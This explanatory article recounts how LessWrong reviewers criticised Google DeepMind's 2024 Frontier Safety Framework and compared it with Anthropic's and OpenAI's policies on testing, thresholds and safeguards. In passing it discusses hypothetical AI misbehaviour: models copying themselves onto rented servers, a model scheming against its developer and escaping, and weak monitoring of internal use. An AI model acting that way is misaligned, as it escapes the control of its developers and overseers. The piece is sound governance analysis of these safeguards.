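# How LessWrong received Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024)

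## What DeepMind published and who responded

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models, published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The policy, about six pages long, addresses severe risks from the company's most capable AI models. It describes how the company plans to test those models for dangerous abilities and what it might do if it finds any. By the next day, a point-by-point review had appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers who worry about AI. A second long analysis followed in June. Both reviewers were glad that DeepMind had published something but found the framework weak.

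Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site about reasoning and decision-making. The Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for technical work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Many regulars on both sites think a sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, and some of them work at companies developing AI. Few binding laws covered that danger in early 2024, so a company's own policy was about the best public evidence of how it would behave. Writers in these circles had been ranking such policies since the UK government asked companies for them ahead of its AI summit in November 2023. *Thoughts on the AI safety summit company policies* ranked DeepMind's policy well below those of Anthropic and OpenAI, though above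 Meta's.

A policy of this kind is supposed to work as a conditional promise. Nobody knows when a model will be able to, for example, guide a novice through a biological attack, so the company names that ability as a threshold, tests its models for signs of it, and decides beforehand which safeguards must be in place if the signs appear. Anthropic issued the first such policy in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a name LessWrong writers often use for all such policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December. DeepMind summarizes the approach as four steps: identify the levels of ability that bring heightened risk, have a procedure for detecting them, prepare mitigation plans in advance, and involve outside parties where appropriate. Mitigations are safeguards against either theft of the model (security mitigations) or misuse of it (deployment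 mitigations).

### The three steps

DeepMind starts by defining Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model may pose heightened risk without added safeguards. To identify a CCL, its researchers take a field such as biosecurity, work out the main ways a model could cause severe harm there, and determine the minimum abilities it would need to do so. According to a footnote, a model's capabilities include anything it could do after reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps).

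The second step is testing. DeepMind promises a set of "early warning evaluations", each with a condition for passing. A model that passes may reach a CCL before the next round of tests. The company is "aiming to evaluate" its models every time effective compute grows sixfold, and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so using twice the hardware with methods three times as efficient also counts as a sixfold increase. DeepMind roughly estimates that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

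Another footnote gives the rule for matching the tests' difficulty to the interval between them. Suppose a model would reach some CCL at effective compute *C*. DeepMind wants tests that it is confident any model will pass by *C*/6. If a model trained with effective compute *c* fails such a test, then *c* must be less than *C*/6, so the next scheduled test, at 6*c*, comes before *C*. A model will therefore pass a test before it reaches the CCL, wherever the scheduled tests fall.

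The arithmetic is sound, but the approach works only if ability grows fairly smoothly with effective compute and somebody knows how hard to make a test for an ability that no model yet has. On the second problem, the company's announcement of the same day, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), cites a recent paper by its Frontier Safety Team. The paper describes ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and includes predictions from expert forecasters.

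The third part of the framework is mitigation. When a model passes a set of early warning evaluations, DeepMind "will formulate a response plan" based on the test results and the setting in which it would deploy the model. If suitable safeguards are not ready by then, DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise early warning test. DeepMind says it aims to have appropriate security in place before a model reaches a CCL, and appropriate deployment safeguards in place before it releases a model with such abilities. Security has to come earlier because someone could steal an unreleased model.

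### Seven thresholds in four domains

Version 1.0 contains seven CCLs.

| Domain | CCL | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Obtain resources by itself and spend them on running more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Give a non-expert significant help in developing known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Give an expert (PhD or above) significant help in developing new threats that could cause a high-severity incident |
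| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations from start to finish |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
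| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Automate the whole of AI research and development for a fraction of what human labour costs |

DeepMind describes a model that meets the last definition as "potentially enabling hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth because the growth rate itself keeps rising, and in theory the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. DeepMind's stated worry is that anyone with enough computers could then quickly obtain abilities beyond those in the other six definitions.

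The seven definitions are short, and the threefold speed-up is the only quantity in them. Three depend on the word "significantly", whose precise meaning DeepMind leaves to the future evaluations.

They also share a focus on misuse, which is easy to miss in the table. DeepMind describes the autonomy domain as covering the *misuse* of models that can act flexibly over long periods, and it treats the machine learning domain the same way. Version 1.0 counts a model that copies itself across rented servers as a risk because a bad actor might direct it. It mentions only under future work that a model might act against people without anyone directing it to.

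### Safeguard levels and unfinished business

DeepMind lists five security levels, 0 to 4, for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove safeguards its developer trained into it. Level 0, "Status quo", means ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication and red-team tests (staged attacks on one's own systems). At level 1, the company restricts access to the raw weights of its most valuable models. At level 2, nobody outside the core research team can access them alone, with exceptions for business need. At level 3, developers who still have solo access must use hardened, closely logged workstations. At level 4, the weights are generally inaccessible to any human. DeepMind matches its levels 1 to 4 to roughly levels 3 to 5 on a more detailed scale from RAND, an American research organisation.

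The deployment levels run from 0 to 3. Level 0 is again current practice, which means safety fine-tuning and general filters. Level 1 aims the usual industry safeguards at the specific dangerous capability and adds periodic red-teaming. At level 2, the company sets a target for how robust the safeguards must be, based on a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use), and deploys only after a red team has shown that the safeguards meet it. Level 2 also calls for some protection inside the company, such as automated monitoring of large-scale internal use. Level 3 would give high confidence that nobody can access the capability, and DeepMind calls how to achieve this "an open research problem".

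Version 1.0 defines levels of security and deployment mitigations but does not assign them to CCLs. The three scales are independent, so a "level 1" CCL does not call for "level 1" mitigations. DeepMind lists the mapping as future work, saying it will develop plans "that map the CCLs to the security and deployment levels described".

The same list also includes more precise models of the risks, forecasts of when CCLs will arrive, and better elicitation, meaning techniques for drawing out everything a model can do so that tests do not underestimate it. DeepMind may add chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which its evaluations already covered, and higher CCLs in the current domains. Misaligned AI, "systems acting adversarially against humans", may require new evaluations and controls. The company was also "exploring" whom to alert when a model crosses an evaluation threshold and how to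 involve independent third parties.

DeepMind called the framework exploratory and expected it to change substantially. It aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, which it thought would be well before the risks materialised. Version 2.0 came out on 4 February 2025, according to the AGORA archive of AI governance documents (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025).

### Seoul and the posts on LessWrong

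DeepMind published its framework four days before the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that sixteen companies, including Google, had signed voluntary commitments on the opening day. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework promised to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the full text, which AGORA reprints as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agree to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose them, and say how they will keep models below them. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep its risks under the threshold. This commitment is weakened by letting companies set their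 own thresholds, but it is still firmer than the corresponding passage in DeepMind's framework, which allows a choice between a pause and additional protocols.

Google did not need the deadline because it had already published its framework. DeepMind was the latest of three signatories, out of sixteen, to have released detailed policies by then, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In March 2025, METR counted twelve developers with such policies.

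Zach Stein-Perlman wrote the first LessWrong post on the framework on 17 May. It was a linkpost, a short post that points to something published elsewhere, with a few lines of his own above long excerpts from DeepMind's announcement. On 30 April, he had launched a website that lists what AI laboratories should do for safety and scores them on it. He described the project as unfunded and "just me" in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024).

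He later edited those lines. The earliest wording survives because a podcast that reads forum posts aloud by machine copied it. In that version of the linkpost, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind*, doubted that the document deserved the name RSP, and he gave four reasons:

- it contained no commitments;
- it hardly discussed safety practices as a function of test results;
- its deployment safeguards were vague and only about misuse;
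- its security practices were "disappointing", being mostly about developers' access to weights, with some people keeping solo access until the fifth of five levels.

He promised a close reading soon. The edited version links to it and drops the fourth reason. He seems to have been tidying the post rather than retracting the complaint, since the complaint is correct on the text and reappears at more length in the close reading. In both versions of the linkpost, he hoped that DeepMind had rushed to publish something before Seoul and would follow it with stronger and more detailed plans. The dates fit that guess, though nothing in the framework or the announcement confirms it.

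Stein-Perlman (2024) posted *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* at 03:00 on 18 May, less than ten hours after the linkpost. He went through the framework nearly line by line and twice told readers to read it themselves. Rohin Shah, whom DeepMind credits as one of the framework's eight developers, replied in the long comment thread that followed, and Stein-Perlman then added corrections to his post.

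On 21 May, Stein-Perlman posted the text of the Seoul commitments with quick notes on which companies already met each paragraph. Part of him thought the agreement was amazing, but he complained that people only noticed which companies had a policy and paid almost no attention to what the policies said or whether the companies were following them.

Zvi Mowshowitz is a blogger whose long weekly newsletter on AI also appears on LessWrong. *AI #65* (Mowshowitz, 2024), the issue of 23 May, listed DeepMind's policy among the topics he had no time for that week. He noted that it was unambitious by initial reports, but said he was reserving judgment. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (Mowshowitz, 2024), published on 18 June, quoted the document, commented on it part by part, and ended by agreeing with Stein-Perlman. Mowshowitz called Stein-Perlman's piece "the other review I have seen",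 which suggests that few people had written about the framework at length after a month.

The votes show the same pattern. A LessWrong post's karma is the total of readers' up and down votes. In an undated copy of the review's page, made no earlier than 20 August 2024, the linkpost had 64 karma, the Seoul post 81 and Mowshowitz's analysis 37. A summary of recent work by DeepMind's safety researchers, posted in August 2024, had 217.

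## What readers praised and criticised in the text

Mowshowitz began his discussion of the document with thanks. He wrote in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* that any framework is "far better than none at all", because outsiders can criticise and improve a plan only once they can see it. Stein-Perlman's review was harsher, but he found the details of the testing plan reasonable, which did not surprise him because DeepMind had published a good paper on testing for dangerous capabilities two months earlier. He was glad to hear about such tests from the company itself and not only from its safety team. He also liked the choice of risk domains and thought the CCL definitions, though brief, covered the right aspects of each danger.

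A commenter under the review agreed that the framework was weak and unambitious, but credited DeepMind with naming automated AI research, and the "hyperbolic growth" it might bring, as a source of risk. Mowshowitz also welcomed the inclusion of that domain. The credit seems deserved, because DeepMind listed faster AI research as a hazard even though it presumably wants it.

### Aims, promises and the pause

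Stein-Perlman's main criticism was that the framework contains no commitments. As part of his evidence, he pointed out that DeepMind often uses "aim" but never "commit". This is true of the official text, including its footnotes, which uses forms of "aim" seven times and no form of "commit". The announcement by Dragan and colleagues does use "commit", but only about Google's AI Principles, the company's general statement of values.

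Stein-Perlman's flat denial that the framework contains commitments overlooks some promises of a sort. DeepMind writes that it "will" formulate a response plan when a model passes the early warning tests, and that it "will" "apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds". These promises are very hard to break, because DeepMind decides what counts as appropriate. Where the company gives a schedule that somebody could check (a round of tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute, implementation by early 2025), it writes "aim" instead. His criticism therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that version 1.0 contains no promise specific enough for an outsider to tell whether DeepMind had broken it.

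If a model triggers its early warning tests before suitable safeguards are ready, DeepMind "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. This is the closest the framework comes to a firm promise. Mowshowitz summarised it as a promise to halt development and deployment if a model reaches a CCL before the mitigations are in place. METR read it similarly and listed it under "Conditions for Halting Development and Deployment".

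Both readings are generous, because a hold is only one of two options DeepMind may choose. Mowshowitz also changed when the hold applies. DeepMind's sentence applies when a model passes a warning test, which should happen before the model reaches the CCL. DeepMind gives no separate instruction for a weakly secured model that turns out to have crossed the CCL already. The general promises of a response plan and appropriate mitigations would apply, as would the rule against deploying the model without suitable safeguards, but none of these requires DeepMind to halt development.

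The end of the sentence gives Mowshowitz's reading some support. Whichever option DeepMind takes, the aim is "to ensure" that no model reaches a CCL without appropriate security and that no model with such abilities is released without appropriate deployment safeguards. If the safeguards never arrive, extra testing cannot ensure this indefinitely, and DeepMind would eventually have to pause. A reader can therefore infer a promise to halt, but only by taking "ensure" literally and trusting DeepMind to notice when testing is no longer enough. DeepMind did not tighten the wording in version 2.0. In AGORA's copy of that version, a response plan "may involve" a hold.

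### Which safeguards for which danger

Both reviewers objected that DeepMind had not matched its mitigation levels to its Critical Capability Levels, which weakened its promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Mowshowitz compared this part of the document to a box labelled "mitigation plan here". Stein-Perlman thought the gap made commitment impossible even in principle. He wrote that DeepMind could have committed to running the tests regularly, but it had not said how it would respond to the results.

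DeepMind's own standard supports this criticism. One of the four steps in its summary of the approach is to prepare mitigation plans "in advance". DeepMind calls version 1.0 a first step towards putting these principles into practice, but that version made little progress on this one. Stein-Perlman also noticed that the plans might come late, since DeepMind says it will formulate a response plan *when* a model reaches the evaluation thresholds.

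Even the levels are provisional. DeepMind calls the listed deployment measures "illustrative" and expects to tailor them to different uses. Dragan and colleagues add that a mitigation plan should consider "the overall balance of benefits and risks", which could justify lighter safeguards for an especially useful model.

Stein-Perlman wrote, without giving a source, that he had heard DeepMind's safety team had better and more detailed plans. He hoped the team was still polishing them rather than having to weaken them to avoid a veto by the company's leadership.

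### A model passes the autonomy test

An example shows how much the missing pieces matter. Suppose a DeepMind model passes the early warning test for Autonomy level 1, the ability to acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. (There would have to be a test first. DeepMind says in version 1.0 only that it will define one, and both reviewers complained that it did not explain how it would recognise the warning signs. Mowshowitz pointed out that a separate paper describes how the company intends to test.)

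Suppose the CCL lies at 60 units of effective compute, though DeepMind doesn't know this, and the company has built the test as it intends to, so that any model passes by 10 units. A model tested at 10 units passes, and effective compute can still grow sixfold before reaching the CCL. A model tested at 9 units may fail. Its next scheduled test then comes at 54 units, where it passes with room for only 11% more effective compute. DeepMind can't tell from the pass alone which of these situations it is in.

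DeepMind must now apply appropriate mitigations and write a response plan based on its analysis of the CCL and the test results. The plan must also consider any other risks DeepMind has found and how it would deploy the model. DeepMind has not set a deadline for the plan or said who approves it. It also has not said which of the five security levels and four deployment levels suits a model that is close to copying itself. It does not have to tell anyone outside the company about the result.

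If the safeguards are not ready, DeepMind can stop or write a more precise test. Writing a new test is reasonable here because it might distinguish a model at 10 units from a model at 54. If a model at 10 units fails the new test and training continues, the next scheduled round would fall at 60, exactly on the CCL, so DeepMind would have to add rounds in between. It does not say how many, and it sets no limit on how often it may write a harder test after a model passes.

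DeepMind rules out deploying "models with CCLs" without appropriate deployment safeguards, but the model in the example does not have the CCL yet. The company could therefore release it with ordinary safeguards and still follow the framework, unless the response plan forbade it.

### High thresholds

How bad that would be depends on how dangerous a model can be while still below a CCL. Stein-Perlman said the thresholds felt high to him. By his count, six of the seven abilities would be "a Really Big Deal" in ordinary terms, and about four would matter for existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. He did not say which, but the one he left out of the six is probably cyber autonomy level 1, since DeepMind notes that people with limited expertise can already attack poorly defended organisations.

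Mowshowitz asked whether the framework's critical capability levels were the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use, then went through the levels one at a time. He compared several with the ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where "critical" is the highest.

| CCL | Mowshowitz's reading |
|---|---|
| Autonomy level 1 | "A five alarm fire", and critical by OpenAI's definition |
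| Biosecurity, level 1 (he did not separate amateurs from experts) | Probably a five-alarm fire in the wrong hands, and very close to critical |
| Cyber autonomy level 1 | Between OpenAI's medium and high, and ought to count as at least high |
| Cyber enablement level 1 | A five-alarm fire in the wrong hands, by construction |
| Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Confusing, because the misuse would consist of helping the wrong people do research |
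| Machine Learning R&D level 2 | "The singularity", the point at which AI progress runs away from human control |

Stein-Perlman rightly stopped short of calling the thresholds *too* high. A threshold only triggers safeguards, so a high one may be fine if the company already protects its models well and adds more protection when a model reaches it, but is reckless if the company does little until then. The framework did not map CCLs to mitigations, so nobody could tell which approach DeepMind intended.

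The commenter who had praised the machine learning domain suspected the worse of the two possibilities. They took DeepMind's label for such abilities, "level 1", as a hint that it would require no substantial new safeguards below that level. They guessed that existing defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) were too weak for a model slightly short of the biosecurity thresholds. The early warning tests partly address this worry, because they should prompt a response some way before a model reaches the CCL, but DeepMind had not yet set out what that response would be.

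Mowshowitz filled in his own mapping from critical capability levels (CCLs) to mitigations. For a model below all the CCLs, he wanted security level 2 or 3 and deployment level 1. For a model at capability level 1, he wanted the highest security and no deployment. At Machine Learning R&D level 2, he would delete the weights unless the developers had built the model on purpose and understood what they were doing far better than anyone did in 2024. These are one blogger's preferences, given partly as jokes, but they at least match dangers with responses.

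### Access to the weights

Stein-Perlman repeated his complaint from the linkpost that some developers can access the model weights alone at every security level below the top one. The framework's text supports this, since even level 3 is explicitly about protecting the accounts of "developers with unilateral access".

Stein-Perlman contrasted this with Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), in which the company said it was implementing "two-party control", under which no one has standing access to critical systems. Employees who need access ask a colleague, give a business reason and get it for a limited time. Stein-Perlman had taken this to mean that nobody could reach the weights alone. A senior DeepMind employee replied in the comments that Anthropic had probably not meant to claim that much, because any company that rents computers from a cloud provider is trusting the provider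 not to look. Cryptography could in principle close that gap, but at great expense. Stein-Perlman conceded that he knew little about the subject, and he had already noted that Anthropic had not announced that the work was finished.

The reply corrects an overstatement about Anthropic, but it does not explain why some of DeepMind's own researchers should keep solo access through level 3. Stein-Perlman thought it was more important to prevent people with access from emailing the weights elsewhere. RAND's final report on protecting model weights (2024) gives reasons to think this is feasible. Most work with a model does not require free access to the full weights, so a company can put them behind interfaces that resist copying, and the large size of the files makes theft easier to spot.

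A second dispute was over Google's existing security. DeepMind labels security level 0 "Status quo". Stein-Perlman took the label as bad news because he had assumed that Google, which has a reputation for good security, was around level 2 or 3. Mowshowitz thought it "utterly bonkers" for a developer of models like Gemini 1.5 Pro to be at level 0, though the major laboratories seemed to be at that level.

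DeepMind describes level 0 as "industry standard" controls but never says that Google does no more. The employee replied that the framework left out many measures because Google already had them, and gave as examples advanced red-teaming and a programme against insider threats. Both come from the third of RAND's five levels, which is roughly where DeepMind places its own level 1. The employee also said they did not know the details personally. These two measures do not show that Google met level 1, which also calls for things the reply did not mention, such as locking down stored copies of models. Google was probably above the bare minimum in May 2024, but neither the framework nor the reply shows by how much.

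### Two unclear terms

Stein-Perlman could not tell whether "deployment" included DeepMind's use of its own models. This mattered to him because much of the risk might come from a company using AI internally to develop more AI. The framework's focus on misuse suggests that the word means release to outside customers. But DeepMind defines Machine Learning R&D level 1 by what a model could do for a laboratory "if deployed widely", which must include use inside the laboratory.

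Staff answered in the comments that "deployment" means external deployment unless otherwise stated. Stein-Perlman credited "Rohin" (Rohin Shah) with this answer and with noticing that the document mentions "internal access" as something distinct, then added a correction to his post. Another commenter was surprised that DeepMind had left such an obvious and crucial distinction unclear. Stein-Perlman said that two weeks earlier he had sent a senior DeepMind employee a list of advice on avoiding ambiguities, with this one at the top.

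The answer clarified the text but also narrowed the policy, because DeepMind's statement about not deploying unprotected models that reach critical capability levels (CCLs) does not cover a model that its own researchers use every day. The security mitigations still apply whether or not DeepMind releases a model, and deployment level 2 includes monitoring of large-scale internal use. Stein-Perlman objected that this monitoring seemed to be directed at employees who misuse a model, while he was more worried about a model that schemes against the company and escapes. DeepMind staff agreed that the deployment mitigations targeted only misuse, and that the machine learning CCLs, along with many of the others, would require thinking about internal deployment.

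Mowshowitz wrote that the framework "explicitly applies to all of Google", but version 1.0 has no such statement. DeepMind refers to "our models" and says the framework complements Google's existing practices. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's review expected compliance to be difficult once several large teams and dozens of projects in one organisation were fine-tuning highly capable models.

The other unclear term was the three-month rule for testing. A released model can become more capable without retraining, as people find better prompts or build better tools around it, and Stein-Perlman saw no mention of tests to catch this. DeepMind's employee said the phrase about three months of fine-tuning progress was supposed to cover models already in use, and called the problem "just poor wording on our part". Stein-Perlman corrected his post again, adding "Yay". Mowshowitz, writing a month later,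 also welcomed the rule but doubted that testing on a fixed schedule would reliably catch problems. Both clarifications were made on the forum, and the official version 1.0 still has the original wording.

### What DeepMind left out

The largest omission was misalignment, which DeepMind deferred to future work. Staff explained that they had started with deliberate misuse because it seemed likely to appear first. Mowshowitz agreed that a model was unlikely to turn against its developers soon, but he was less sure than DeepMind seemed to be, and he wanted the company to start checking now as part of its autonomy tests. He also objected to DeepMind listing "misaligned AI" as one more possible risk, which seemed to him to treat models as aligned unless something specific goes wrong. He thinks they are misaligned by default. Whichever view is right, he argued, a sufficiently capable model could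 be dangerous before anyone releases or steals it, just by communicating with the people testing it, and neither kind of mitigation in version 1.0 addresses that case.

Mowshowitz called persuasion the "obviously missing" domain. DeepMind had covered it in an earlier paper on dangerous capabilities and had tested Gemini 1.5 for it, so he presumed that a later version of the framework would include it. A commenter argued that AI research, autonomy, cyberattacks and perhaps weapons of mass destruction were much more likely than persuasion to cause extreme harm in the next few years, and guessed that DeepMind's team agreed. That would explain the omission, though DeepMind gives no reason in the framework. Mowshowitz also wanted a search for dangers that nobody had thought to list, which he said Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies lacked too. The absence of chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons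 troubled him less because he found biology more frightening.

Stein-Perlman's remaining complaints were about accountability. DeepMind did not promise to publish test results, announce when a model had reached a threshold, or let outsiders do any testing. It was still considering whom to alert and how to involve third parties, and he remarked that its sentence about alerts did not parse. Although DeepMind had not promised to publish results, the employee pointed out that it had included dangerous-capability results in its technical report on Gemini 1.5.

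In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from later that May, Stein-Perlman found only one recent case of a laboratory giving an outside evaluator access to a model before release: DeepMind had shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with groups that apparently included the UK's AI Safety Institute. The access was shallow, because the testers got models with safety training in place and could not fine-tune them. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may look less capable than it is, and a thief with the weights could remove that training, so such tests reveal little about what would happen after a theft.

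## How readers compared it with Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies

DeepMind published its framework after Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs, and its critics already knew those two policies well. At the top of his review, Stein-Perlman told readers to compare the policies. Mowshowitz had written long posts on both earlier policies, and he began his analysis of DeepMind's framework with an update on the other two.

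Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level sets the safeguards required for models of a given capability. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Before training such a model, Anthropic must have security strong enough that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal the model's weights. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but committed to doing so before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

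Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI scores a model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It scores the model once without safeguards and once with them. It may deploy the model only if the score with safeguards is medium or lower, and may develop it further only if that score is high or lower.

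| | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | Every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Every 4x and every 3 months | At every rise of more than 2x, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Thresholds | Seven CCLs in four domains | ASL-3 defined, ASL-4 still to come | Four grades in each of four categories |
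| Link from threshold to safeguard | None yet | A list of security and deployment measures for ASL-3 | Cut-offs for deployment and development, with tighter security from "high" |
| Internal deployment | Outside the meaning of "deployment", with some monitoring at deployment level 2 | ASL-3 deployment measures apply | Outside the meaning of "deployment", with no separate rule |
| Firmness of wording | "Aiming to" test; would pause "or" add protocols | "We commit to pause" | "Only models" under the cut-offs can go ahead |

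The policies differ most in what happens after a worrying test result. If a model triggers one of Anthropic's tests before the required security is ready, Anthropic pauses training and investigates. If the test was too cautious, Anthropic writes a better one and updates its policy before resuming. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model is already past it, Anthropic locks down the weights and senior executives consider deleting them. DeepMind may also write a more precise test, but it does not say that training stops in the meantime.

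Anthropic said that, after consulting governments, it might substantially loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the company's safety advisory group, though the board can overrule the leadership.

### Two, three or six checks

Mowshowitz's most concrete comparison was of how often the companies test their models. DeepMind's schedule has a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and OpenAI's at every doubling. If a company trained its next model with a hundred times the effective compute of the last one it tested, there would be two intermediate tests on DeepMind's schedule, three on Anthropic's and six on OpenAI's.

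The multiples are only roughly comparable because the companies measure effective compute differently. Anthropic estimates how much computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods, and tracks this through measures such as the model's prediction error. DeepMind combines model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and computing power in a single figure. OpenAI does not define the term.

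METR wrote that all three policies "require" tests both after significant rises in effective compute and at regular intervals. That overstates the commitments of DeepMind, which only aims to run these tests, and of OpenAI, which promises to test as often as needed but sets no fixed interval in the passage METR quotes.

In an earlier review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz had praised OpenAI for testing at every doubling of effective compute, when Anthropic promised to test only at every second doubling. By June 2024, in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, he doubted that OpenAI would do it. He cited outside estimates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could need as many as eight evaluations, or perhaps closer to four, each with a pause in training. Even four did not sound to him like something OpenAI would do. Over eight doublings, a 256-fold increase, DeepMind would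 test three times. OpenAI may not need to pause training, because it describes testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

All three policies assume that capabilities rise smoothly with compute, and Mowshowitz pointed out that a company depends more on that assumption when the gaps between its tests are wider. If a dangerous ability appeared at 1.5 times the effective compute of the last test, with no weaker form beforehand, OpenAI's next test would come at about 1.3 times the compute at which the ability appeared. Anthropic's would come at about 2.7 times that compute, and DeepMind's at 4 times.

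DeepMind meant its safety buffer, the sixfold margin between its warning tests and a Critical Capability Level (CCL), to cover the gap. The buffer does not protect against an abrupt jump in capability, because the model would fail the easier test as well.

Even with smooth growth, DeepMind's buffer was only as wide as the gap between its tests. Anthropic aimed for the same sixfold buffer but tested every fourfold increase, explicitly so that training could continue safely during evaluations. In the earlier example, the model that failed at 9 units would next be tested at 54, leaving room for only 11% more compute before the CCL at 60. On Anthropic's schedule it would be tested at 36, leaving room for 67% more. The extra room matters because serious tests can take a long time. OpenAI gave no figure for a buffer, but its restrictions were to begin when it reached a risk level or forecast that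 it would.

Mowshowitz called the move to sixfold "at best pushing it". The arithmetic supports his view, unless DeepMind designs its tests with a larger buffer than the minimum it announced.

### Promising and unpromising

Stein-Perlman ended his review, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, by briefly ranking the other companies. He called Anthropic's policy promising so far, though it lacked the "all-important" tests and safety practices for ASL-4. He called OpenAI's unpromising, writing that its thresholds were far too high, that it had nothing about internal deployment, and that OpenAI might have to share its models with Microsoft regardless. OpenAI had also released GPT-4o without its risk scorecard. He was confident in these claims but left out his reasons, and noted that others disagreed.

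One commenter thought that calling Anthropic's policy promising and OpenAI's unpromising overstated the difference between them. OpenAI had at least written down what it would do about very dangerous models, including ones that could act or do AI research on their own, while Anthropic had avoided the problem by making no commitments about ASL-4. The labels might therefore reward Anthropic for "not engaging with the hardest parts of the problem", or penalise OpenAI for offering its best guess. The commenter agreed that OpenAI's thresholds were too high but expected to think the same of Anthropic's once they existed. They also came away with a much clearer idea of how OpenAI planned to handle risks.

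Stein-Perlman replied that he thought Anthropic was thinking better about most things. He considered its ASL-3 reasonable, but OpenAI's thresholds and associated commitments unreasonable. He conceded that if Anthropic set the ASL-4 threshold too high, or attached poor commitments to it, its policy would be at least as bad as OpenAI's. But he argued that a gap in the first version didn't rule out an excellent second version, and that Anthropic had acknowledged the gap. He added that this mattered more for predicting what a company would do than for judging its current commitments.

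Stein-Perlman also thought it was a big deal that Anthropic treated internal deployment like external deployment, while OpenAI had almost no protections for internal deployment. He was right about Anthropic, which applies its ASL-3 deployment measures to outputs produced "externally or internally", keeps logs of internal use for at least 30 days, and monitors them for harmful use and for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. OpenAI defines deployment as release "for external impact", though its security measures from "high" upwards would restrict who can access a model inside the company. His original "nothing" was therefore an overstatement, but his later "almost no protections" is about right.

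Stein-Perlman and the commenter ended up agreeing on nearly every detail, but still disagreed about the overall grade. Both found internal use of dangerous models alarming, thought OpenAI's thresholds were too high, and counted Anthropic's treatment of internal use in its favour. The commenter described Anthropic's policy as an initial one with few hard commitments and a focus on misuse, which Stein-Perlman called "also a fine characterization". Other commenters then discussed whether careful use of existing safety techniques could make it acceptable for companies to run very capable models internally.

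The commenter was right that Stein-Perlman's "promising" was partly a forecast, but wrong that Anthropic had made no commitments around ASL-4. Anthropic had promised to define that level before training an ASL-3 model, so it would have to stop training if it triggered the ASL-3 tests and had not yet written the definition. The promise did not settle how good the definition would be. By December 2025 Anthropic had added a higher threshold for CBRN weapons. According to the text METR quotes, a model reaches it by substantially helping state weapons programmes that already have expert teams, which is a high bar, as the commenter had expected.

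### Whether a company keeps to its policy

Mowshowitz liked OpenAI's document more than Stein-Perlman did. He thought it would be "pretty good" if OpenAI followed its spirit. He considered its critical thresholds too high, but he valued having concrete ones when Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. He was starting to worry that Anthropic still had not done so after so many months.

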